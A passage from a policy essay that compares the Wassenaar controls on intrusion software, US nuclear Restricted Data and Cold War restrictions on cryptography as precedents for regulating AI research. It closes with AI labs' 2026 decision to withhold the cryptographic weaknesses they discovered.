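Wolf explains that the members left out the software because anyone with an infected device could become an "exporter" by forwarding an infected e-mail. That exclusion was sensible, but the fourth row reversed much of it. In export law, "technology" means the information needed to develop, make or use an item, so it can be a document, an e-mail or a conversation. In principle, a company could send a sample of intrusion software abroad without a licence but needed one to explain to a foreign colleague how to write it.

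### Why defenders met the definition

Companies hire penetration testers to try to break into their networks and find the weak points before a criminal does. For the test to be useful, the testers' tools have to avoid detection, defeat protections and extract data as an attacker's tools do, so they fit the definition exactly. The difference is that the network's owner has given permission, which nobody can determine by examining the software.

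Other defensive products came close enough to the definition of intrusion software to cause concern. Recovery tools communicate with malicious software to regain control of an infected machine, and some updates bypass a program's protections to repair it. Critics writing for Just Security warned early on that the new language did not clearly separate spyware from automatic updaters or information about vulnerabilities.

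The technology entry affected people who had no product to sell. Suppose a researcher in Brazil finds a flaw in an American company's program. To judge the danger and write a reliable fix, the company's engineers need to know exactly how someone could exploit the flaw, so the two sides exchange the kind of information a spyware developer would want. Many such researchers are self-taught, and the company may never have heard of them before their first message, in which case it could not have applied for a licence in advance.

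The same problem is more urgent when responding to an attack, because a bank with offices in several countries may have to share technical details across borders within hours. The matrix-orthogonalization routine has a similar double use, but delaying a paper on matrices does less damage than holding up an attack warning.

### The American proposal of 2015

The US Commerce Department normally puts Wassenaar changes straight into force. While drafting this rule, however, its officials began to worry that the technology entry would harm American cyber defence, so they asked for public comments first. They published the proposal in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015).

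It required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The department listed penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" among the covered items. It also withdrew most of the usual licence exceptions, leaving mainly those for exports for the US government. Officials would look favourably on some applications, such as those to export to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies. By default, they would refuse applications for any item that included or supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws still unknown to the program's maker. They could also demand the relevant source code.

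The department received 264 comments in 60 days, and Wolf told Congress that virtually all were negative. By his summary, they made three main objections:

- The definition was too broad and failed technically, because it would cover recovery tools, defensive research tools and software for repairing systems.
- The rule would put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate work, including tests that the owner of a network had ordered.
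- The technology entry could cripple research by slowing the exchange of information about flaws.

The commenters disagreed about the remedy. Some thought that applying the Wassenaar text in any way would significantly harm security, while others supported its aims and asked for exceptions and better definitions. Wolf was summarizing the comments and did not endorse every technical claim. But he had already conceded the main point in a speech, *Remarks of Kevin J. Wolf* (2015), telling exporters that the rule's impact would be "dramatically greater than originally intended".

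Members of Congress also objected, and 125 of them signed a letter of concern to the national security adviser, according to the hearing record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Wassenaar* (2017). At the hearing in January 2016, Vann H. Van Diepen admitted for the State Department that the proposal had "missed the mark" (*Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen*, 2016). His colleague Ann Ganzer told lawmakers that the government would have negotiated differently if it had known what it had since learned, according to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016).

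*United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* (Hall, 2016) reports that Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker confirmed in a letter of March 1, 2016, that the government would not enact the proposed controls for the time being. It would try to change the Wassenaar text instead.

Van Diepen also said in the definition's favour that most other members had applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy". The wording alone may therefore not have caused the trouble. Hinck partly blames the American version, because the Commerce Department had removed existing exemptions and provided none for research. But he also reports that security companies objected to the Wassenaar wording itself.

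Both explanations are probably right. The text was broad enough to cover defensive work, and officials elsewhere may have chosen not to apply it to such work. Van Diepen gave no figures on licences or abandoned projects, so the lack of complaints abroad could also mean that few researchers knew about the rule. Lenient officials can make a broad rule tolerable, but researchers then depend on officials staying lenient.

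### The exemptions of 2017

The American delegation brought in outside specialists for the new talks. Katie Moussouris, an expert on reporting software flaws, writes in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* (The Hill) that she and Iain Mulholland joined the technical meetings from June 2016. Mulholland had testified at the January hearing as a vice president of the software company VMware. In December 2016 the United States failed to persuade the other 40 members to accept narrower language, but they agreed a year later.

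The members made three main changes. They changed the wording on operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which describes a spyware operator's console better than a recovery tool. They excluded software that only provides updates, as long as the system's owner or administrator permits it and the update does not turn the program into a controlled item or intrusion software. They also excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

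The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the later American rule, defines these two activities. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying, reporting or communicating a flaw to the people or organizations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it.

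The members therefore kept the definition of intrusion software and added exceptions. Each new exception for technology depends on the activity involved and who receives the technology. The Brazilian researcher can send her report to the company that makes the program, because the company is responsible for fixing it. If she sends the same report to a friend abroad who studies such flaws, the exception may not apply.

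This approach worked partly because security specialists already had a settled practice for reporting flaws, with a recognizable recipient and purpose, so the drafters only had to describe it. Hinck noted at the time that the exceptions did not clearly help legitimate tools with other uses. For example, a penetration test that finds nothing involves no vulnerability to disclose and no incident to respond to.

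### The American rule and its licence exception

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published its new rule in October 2021. The rule adopted the Wassenaar exclusions and added License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which lets companies send controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence.

| Recipient or use | Is a licence needed for a controlled tool? |
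|---|---|
| Recipients in most countries | No |
| Government bodies in countries that raise security, proliferation or arms-embargo concerns | Yes, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| Private recipients in some of those countries, such as China | Yes, except for disclosure and incident response, or if the recipient is a US subsidiary, bank, insurer or medical institution |
| Anyone in Cuba, Iran and a few other countries | Yes |
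| Any recipient, if the exporter knows or has reason to know of a planned use without the owner's permission | Yes |

The last row adds a condition about the owner's permission, which the 2013 definition lacked. It also makes the rule depend on both what the program does and what the exporter knows about the customer.

By the bureau's rough estimate, about 1,010 shipments a year in the new categories would qualify for the exception and 50 would still need a licence. The exception therefore removes the licence requirement from about 95 percent of them. Including some older categories, the bureau expected 170 extra applications a year, at 29.6 minutes each:

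170 × 29.6 ÷ 60 ≈ 84 hours

At $30 an hour, that comes to about $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate but offered no other figure. The objection is reasonable, because the calculation covers filling in the application but not the time companies spend working out whether they need to apply.

The bureau received only 12 comments on this rule, compared with 264 in 2015. Some commenters still thought the exceptions were too narrow, because researchers often share information that has nothing to do with repairing a particular flaw, and they may want to prevent incidents as well as respond to them. The bureau replied in the Federal Register (2022) that many of these activities had never been controlled, and promised to clarify this in guidance instead of changing the rule's text.

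Another company complained that it would have to check whether foreign researchers worked for a government before talking to them. The bureau accepted that this would sometimes be necessary but kept the requirement, because governments could otherwise get controlled items through people acting for them.

The final rule of May 2022, issued more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision, also closed a loophole. An exporter could have added encryption features to a controlled tool so that it counted as an encryption item. The tool would then have qualified for a different exception, which lacked the condition about the owner's permission. The bureau added the condition to that exception. It also corrected a mistake in its own text that had made one of the narrow exceptions wider than intended.

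### Effects on the spyware trade

There is much less evidence about whether the control limited spyware. Hinck reports that revelations about European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators continued after the EU put intrusion software on its control list in 2015. The European Commission (2016) proposed further controls on such technology, partly to protect human rights. Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member but automatically adopts the Wassenaar list, tried to define intrusion software more rigorously in early 2016, then substantially loosened its licensing requirements a few months later.

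The continued sales show that the control did not end the trade, but not how many sales it prevented. A licensing rule also allows any sale that a government approves. If officials license spyware for a repressive customer, the policy has failed even though the definition correctly identified the product as needing a license.

Governments have used export law against two of the three companies that Wolf named. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016 and required it to seek approval for individual sales outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with supplying surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. Both cases suggest that export controls could reach their intended targets, but they do not show that fewer dissidents were spied on, since a customer that one company must refuse can look for another supplier. At the 2016 hearing,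 Rep. Cedric Richmond passed on experts' concern that repressive governments might turn to criminal suppliers.

The evidence that the proposed rule was too broad is stronger, although the commenters were predicting harm from a rule that never took effect, and many of them had products to sell. Their case is still convincing because the Commerce Department, which had good reason to defend its proposal, agreed that it went too far.

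### How a research ban would differ

A definition that mistakenly covers harmless work would do more damage in a ban on AI research than in an export control. An official can still approve a licence for harmless exports, though the applicant loses time and perhaps a customer. An American security company could also keep developing its tools at home, although sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee there could count as an export. A ban would stop the research itself, and a researcher covered by mistake would need an exemption like those in the draft treaty before she could continue.

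Exports are also easier to see than research. A spyware sale has a buyer, a contract and a payment, so an official can ask who will receive the product and what they want it for, and the American exception depends on the answers. A laboratory that improves its own training method has no outside recipient, and its small experiments may, as Scher admits, go undetected. The American export control also does not apply to published information, whereas the draft treaty would prohibit publishing banned research.

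Exports of finished products are the easiest to see. Information can cross a border in an e-mail or a telephone call without anyone outside the conversation knowing that it was exported. The technology entry, the part of the Wassenaar control most like a restriction on research, was therefore the hardest to enforce. It also worried Commerce officials the most when they began drafting their rule.

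## Nuclear data and cryptography as earlier restricted subjects

In a December 2024 interview with Bari Weiss, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said Biden administration officials had told him that the government had classified areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics of AI.

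He had already told the story by July 2024, when Fortune (2024) quoted what he called the official's exact words, including a threat to classify "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". His business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave another version in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). Horowitz says he argued that AI is mathematics, so regulating models means outlawing mathematics. In his account, the official replied that the government could do that and had done so with nuclear physics in the 1940s, and that some of that work was still classified.

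These accounts do not identify who made the remark. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes a 2024 podcast in which the investors list senior officials they had met, including Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Sullivan told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that his conversation with Andreessen had a very different tone, but he did not address the remark about physics. No official seems to have publicly confirmed or denied it. Andreessen and Horowitz had reasons to make the story sound alarming, since they invest in AI companies and first told it to explain why they were backing Donald Trump, but both remember much the same exchange.

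The United States restricted nuclear information by law and later tried to restrict cryptography, the science of secret codes. It defined what was restricted very differently in the two cases.

### Restricted Data

Nuclear secrecy began with the scientists. Glenn Seaborg's group in California discovered plutonium in December 1940 and sent two letters to a physics journal, but the details were not published until after the war, according to a review in Inference of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy. The army took over during the war and kept the whole bomb project secret. Congress then had to decide what should stay secret in peacetime.

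The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning" three things:

- "the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons"
- "the production of fissionable material"
- "the use of fissionable material in the production of power"

The category left out any data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish without harming national security. Fissionable material meant plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and anything else the commission judged able to release a lot of energy in a chain reaction. In 1954 Congress added the "design" of weapons to the first item and renamed fissionable material "special nuclear material", but kept the definition's structure.

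"All data" is about as broad as a legal phrase can be, but the definition limits it to data about a weapon, a material and a use of that material. Nobody could do much with any of these without a mine, an enrichment plant or a reactor. Congress did not restrict nuclear physics as a field, and a court could apply most of the definition without deciding where nuclear physics ends and chemistry begins.

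Restricted Data also differs from other government secrets in how it becomes secret. An official has to decide to classify an ordinary military report, but information that fits the 1946 definition is secret from the moment someone creates it until the government releases it. Lawyers call this "born secret", although the phrase does not appear in the Act. The government has long maintained that the rule applies to private citizens too. On that view, if a physicist who had never worked for the government designed a better bomb at home, her design would be Restricted Data.

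The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not make a researcher a criminal for having an idea about nuclear weapons. The penalties for disclosing restricted data depended on her state of mind. She could get ten years in prison if she had reason to believe that someone would use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and a heavier sentence if that was her aim.

The commission did use the category against private research. In the 1960s several American companies were spending their own money to develop gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. In 1967 the commission told them to stop. The order may be the closest American precedent for a ban on AI capabilities research, because it halted work by private engineers who had no government secrets to give away. But officials had little trouble recognizing the work, because a centrifuge for uranium has few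 other uses.

### The physics that stayed open

The Act also instructed the commission to encourage the exchange of scientific information. The government had already released the Smyth Report in August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The report explained the general physics of the bomb and left out most of the engineering.

Research on quantum mechanics, relativity, cosmic rays, particle accelerators and most of the physics of atomic nuclei remained open. Between the 1940s and the 1970s, physicists developed the current theory of elementary particles in ordinary journals. That makes it hard to accept Horowitz's suggestion in The Innermost Loop that secrecy may explain why fundamental physics has advanced so little since Einstein's time. He admits he does not know what the government classified.

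The official's claim had some basis, however. In a few places, the physics of weapons overlaps with physics that has other uses. One is inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers crush a pellet of fuel until its atoms fuse. It might one day supply electricity, but it shares some processes with a hydrogen bomb. Much of the research on pellets stayed secret for a couple of decades, until the Department of Energy, the commission's successor in this role, released most of it in the early 1990s.

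Declassification gradually shrank the category of restricted data. The third item in the definition, on power production, in principle covered everything an engineer needs to run a nuclear power station. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep reviewing what it could release. In 1955 the United States and other countries released large amounts of reactor data at a conference in Geneva, and in 1958 the United States released its work on controlled magnetic fusion. Students can now learn reactor engineering from textbooks, although the wording of the definition still covers the subject.

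Nuclear secrecy works like the technique whitelist in the draft treaty, whose drafters treat it as a precedent. Everything inside the boundary is forbidden until an official permits it. In 1946 this had little effect on outsiders, because nearly everyone who knew much about making plutonium worked for the government or had until recently. If Congress passed the same rule for "all data concerning the training of neural networks", the method that fits the galaxy-and-star model would immediately become secret, along with much of the statistics taught to undergraduates, and officials would have to start by releasing almost everything.

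### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 a small magazine, The Progressive, tested the limits of "born secret" with an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training. Morland wanted to show that secrecy about the hydrogen bomb prevented public debate without protecting anyone. He read encyclopedia articles and other open literature, toured weapons factories with the government's permission, and interviewed scientists, and from this he worked out roughly how the bomb's parts fit together.

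The magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. When the editors refused, the government sued, and in March 1979 Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication. He rejected the magazine's argument that everything in the article was already public. He thought Morland had combined ideas that no single public source contained, and that a mistake could lead to thermonuclear war.

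The judge's reasoning fits the definition well, since the article plainly concerned the design of atomic weapons. But it makes the boundary very hard to locate in advance. Officials release facts one at a time, but the secret may lie in a combination. A hundred harmless facts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and nobody can check them all before each release. Morland, the article's author, had a similar problem because he had no security clearance and could not look up which of his guesses were correct and therefore illegal to print.

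The lawsuit itself revealed some of the secret, because the government's objections to particular passages showed anyone following the case that Morland was on the right track. Other people began to search the same sources, and one found a detailed weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained similar information. The government dropped its case the next day, and The Progressive published the article in its November issue.

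No appeals court ever ruled on whether "born secret" is constitutional when applied to a private person working from public sources, so the case is weak authority for either side. It does show that a restriction can define its subject clearly and still fail if people can rebuild the restricted knowledge from unrestricted knowledge. This would be the normal situation in AI. For example, Jordan and colleagues made Muon by combining momentum, which every machine-learning course covers, with a matrix routine from around 1970.

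### Secrecy orders on ciphers

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, employed most of the Americans who did advanced cryptography. Then academics took it up. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a way for two strangers to communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised a practical system, RSA, which websites still use.

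The government had no law like the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography, so officials tried to use existing laws. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that papers at its conferences might break the rules on arms exports. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that using those rules to stop scientists from publishing their ideas would be unconstitutional.

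The government could also restrict cryptography through the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets an agency ask the patent office to keep an invention secret if disclosure would harm national security. In the spring of 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order after applying for a patent on a cipher device. A group of inventors in Seattle who had designed a scrambler for voice calls received one too. Anyone who broke an order faced up to two years in prison. Davida's university protested, newspapers reported the story, and the government withdrew his order within about two months. It withdrew the Seattle inventors' order in the autumn.

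The 1951 Act does not define cryptography or any other subject. Officials judge each invention individually, which avoids having to write a general boundary, but inventors cannot know beforehand whether their work will be restricted. The Act also covers only people who apply for a patent, so Davida could have published the same mathematics as a paper without encountering it. Rivest and his colleagues let Scientific American describe RSA in August 1977. When they filed for their patent months later, a secrecy order would have been pointless.

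### Voluntary review

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then asked the universities for a compromise. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. In its report of February 1981, the group recommended a voluntary system rather than the compulsory one, backed by law, that it had also considered. Authors would send manuscripts on cryptography to the NSA before publication, and the agency would promptly suggest any changes it wanted and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser, and could still ignore the advice after that.

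The group treated its field as the making and breaking of codes, and left the NSA to specify as precisely as possible which papers it wanted to see. A loose definition does limited harm when compliance is voluntary. A mathematician who was unsure whether the definition covered her paper could legally choose whether to send it to the agency.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought that restraints would damage research in mathematics, computer science and engineering, since cryptography draws on all three, and that people outside government needed open research to protect their own data. He wrote that the NSA could do its job by staying ahead of everyone else. His objection was stronger than it may have looked in 1981, when banks were the main civilian users of encryption, because the public research that the NSA wanted to review later protected online shopping, medical records and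 private messages.

Some authors did send in their papers, but the system depended on the cooperation of everyone who saw a paper. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on fast ciphers for ordinary computers. Xerox agreed, but a copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

### Where cryptography stops

The study group could not have written a precise definition even if it had wanted one, as a small example of RSA shows. A user chooses two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. To send her the number 4, a stranger raises it to the third power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

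4³ = 64, and 64 − 33 = 31

The stranger sends 31. The user decrypts it with a secret exponent, 7, again keeping the remainder. Since 31 is two less than 33, it behaves like −2:

(−2)⁷ = −128, and −128 + 4 × 33 = 4

She used her two primes, 3 and 11, to calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and then chose 7 because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. An eavesdropper who could split 33 into 3 and 11 could find the 7 the same way. Real keys use primes with hundreds of digits, and no published method can split their product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

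The decryption works because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. The system is safe only as long as nobody finds a fast way to factor large numbers, which is one of the oldest problems in number theory. A paper on factoring is thus a contribution to pure mathematics and also, potentially, a way to read other people's messages. Nobody foresaw this for long. In 1940 the number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote that his subject had no warlike use that anyone had discovered. (He said the same of relativity.)

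Coding theory posed a similar problem. Engineers use error-correcting codes to add extra digits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors caused by noise. Spacecraft need these codes to send pictures to Earth. In 1978 Robert McEliece turned one family of them into an encryption system by disguising the code so that only someone who knew the disguise could correct the errors. His paper appeared in a progress report on the antenna network NASA uses to communicate with its probes. A rule on cryptography would have had to cover that paper but not the rest of the volume, although the mathematics was much the same.

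Secrecy did not stop other people from finding such ideas either. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, found a version of RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but Rivest and his colleagues found it again in 1977, working from published number theory and Diffie and Hellman's idea.

### Encryption as a munition

Of the restrictions on cryptography, only the arms export rules lasted. Until the end of 1996, the State Department's munitions list, which also contains tanks and missiles, included software that could keep information secret. The list defined this software broadly, by what it could do, and the department narrowed the definition with exceptions, which produced some odd results.

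| Item | Treatment in the mid-1990s |
|---|---|
| Software for cash machines, or for checking that nobody has altered a message | Not a munition |
| Mass-market software with certain ciphers and 40-bit keys | Exportable after a quick review |
| A web browser with strong encryption | Munition |
| *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with printed source code | Free to export |
| A disk with source code from the same book | Munition |

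The engineer Phil Karn asked about the book and the disk in 1994 to show how strange the boundary was, and then sued over the answer. The department had a practical reason for treating them differently, since a program on a disk is ready to use, while printed code must first be typed in or scanned. But anyone abroad could do that, and supporters of the encryption program PGP soon began exporting its code as books for that purpose.

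Commercial software put more pressure on the rule than textbooks did. By the 1990s encryption was becoming a feature of ordinary products. Netscape had to make a strong version of its browser for Americans and a weak one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, used a network of workstations to search them and decrypted a message from the weak version in eight days. In January 1997 a student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

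The export limit on key length was based on scale, and it became outdated just as limits on training compute do. Keys of the permitted length became less secure as computers got faster, while a fixed limit on training compute allows more capable AI over time. Officials had to keep changing the key limit, and American companies complained that foreign customers were meanwhile buying from foreign competitors.

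### Bernstein's program

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, attacked the boundary with a piece of mathematics. He had noticed that the government controlled encryption but not hash functions, which scramble a file into a short fingerprint so that people can check whether it has changed. His program, Snuffle, turns any suitable hash function into a cipher. It feeds the secret key and the earlier part of the message through the hash function and combines the output with the next part of the message, digit by digit, writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they agree:

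message 1011, hash output 0110 → ciphertext 1101

The receiver, who has the same key, computes the same hash output and combines it with the ciphertext:

ciphertext 1101, hash output 0110 → message 1011

A few lines of code thus turned an uncontrolled function into a controlled one. Muon is related to the orthogonalization routine in much the same way.

In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish his paper and code. Officials told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and in April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. That December she held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on that speech. President Clinton had meanwhile ordered the transfer of commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls. In 1997 Patel ruled against those controls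 as well.

The case did not settle the matter, though advocates often cite it as if it had. A panel of the federal appeals court agreed with Patel by two votes to one in May 1999, but the court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before they could do so, the Commerce Department freed most retail encryption products and let people post public source code if they notified the government. The case ended in 2003 without a ruling from the larger group. Another appeals court held in 2000, in a suit by the law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

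A ban on publishing AI methods would meet the same free-speech objection in the United States, and it is uncertain how the Supreme Court would rule. Judge Warren's 1979 order suggests that a court may allow censorship if it fears a catastrophe. The Bernstein rulings suggest that the possibility that code is dangerous is not enough, though the 1999 panel limited its reasoning to source code that people can read and discuss. The billions of weights in a trained model would be harder to defend as speech because nobody reads them. The Constitution may therefore allow more restrictions on finished models than on the research behind them.

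### Withholding a finding

The newest restriction in cryptography covers particular findings, so it does not need a definition of the field. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Constantin (2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods, and The Rupture Brief (2026) reports that they have also restricted access to the findings and named no algorithm.

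The companies restricted particular results, and everyone else may still publish on factoring, codes or ciphers. Anthropic's conduct suggests that it restricts results affecting cryptography in use. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and the other improved on known attacks against a deliberately shortened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither affected any system in use, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now.

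That is a much easier boundary to apply than "cryptography". The people who decide already have the result, so they don't have to forecast what it might lead to, and they can check whether anyone uses the broken algorithm. The restriction also has a natural end, because publishing the attack would do far less harm once banks and governments have changed to the new standards. The two companies plan to make that change in their own systems by mid-2027. Publication after the change could still expose old messages that someone had recorded.

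Still, the secrecy has drawbacks. Owners of computer systems do not know whether they use the affected algorithms, and outside experts cannot check how serious the problem is. Official statements have not helped much. The Rupture Brief notes that on December 2 the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three agencies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The brief objects that two companies and the officials they consult are becoming the private owners of this knowledge. Other researchers can also learn from the announcement that there is something to find, as they could from the lawsuit against The Progressive. The companies acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such work.

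Companies could not restrict AI capabilities research in the same way. An attack on a cipher does harm when outsiders learn of it, so whoever discovers it can prevent the harm by keeping it secret. A laboratory that keeps a better training method secret can still use it to build larger models, so secrecy would not reassure people who want a ban.

### Which precedent fits AI

The argument for the nuclear precedent starts with the specialized chips needed for frontier training, which could play the role that plutonium played in the 1946 definition. The Biden administration's policy was closer to this approach than Andreessen's story suggests. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2026), Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser in that White House, says he had concluded by about 2020 that computing power was "the fulcrum". He and his colleagues spent 2021 and 2022 preparing export controls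 on advanced chips. Those controls specify a physical product and its performance, and do not restrict linear algebra.

Chips are a weaker basis for restrictions than plutonium, though. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, however good the design. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the computation AI needs, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount. AI chips are also used for weather forecasting and protein research, while weapons-grade plutonium has very few civilian uses.

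Those who prefer the cryptographic precedent point out that AI relies on general mathematics, such as gradient descent and matrix multiplication, which universities all over the world teach. In 1946 the government was protecting a secret it already held, whereas in AI, as in cryptography after 1976, it would have to make published work secret. Sullivan told Axios that AI, unlike atomic weapons, has been developed by private companies, outside government and security clearances. A rule modelled on "born secret" would therefore apply mostly to people who had never agreed to keep secrets.

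Andreessen's argument supports a slightly weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Universities could teach nuclear physics throughout the Cold War because the Atomic Energy Act restricted weapons engineering and not the underlying science. A government could similarly leave linear algebra alone and restrict the details of how laboratories train their largest models.

A secrecy rule would work best for knowledge that people can get only with scarce equipment. Measuring how plutonium behaves required plutonium, so people who had none could not easily replace measurements that were withheld. RSA was different, since a good mathematician could rediscover it without special equipment. AI research contains both kinds of knowledge. Moonshot AI needed a large cluster to learn how Muon behaves in a model with a trillion parameters, and a competitor without one could not easily find out. The coefficients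 in Polar Express come from a theorem and a few hours of computing. A law could keep the first kind of result secret for some years, but for the second kind it would have the same trouble as the rules on cryptography, because anyone who knew the problem could solve it again.
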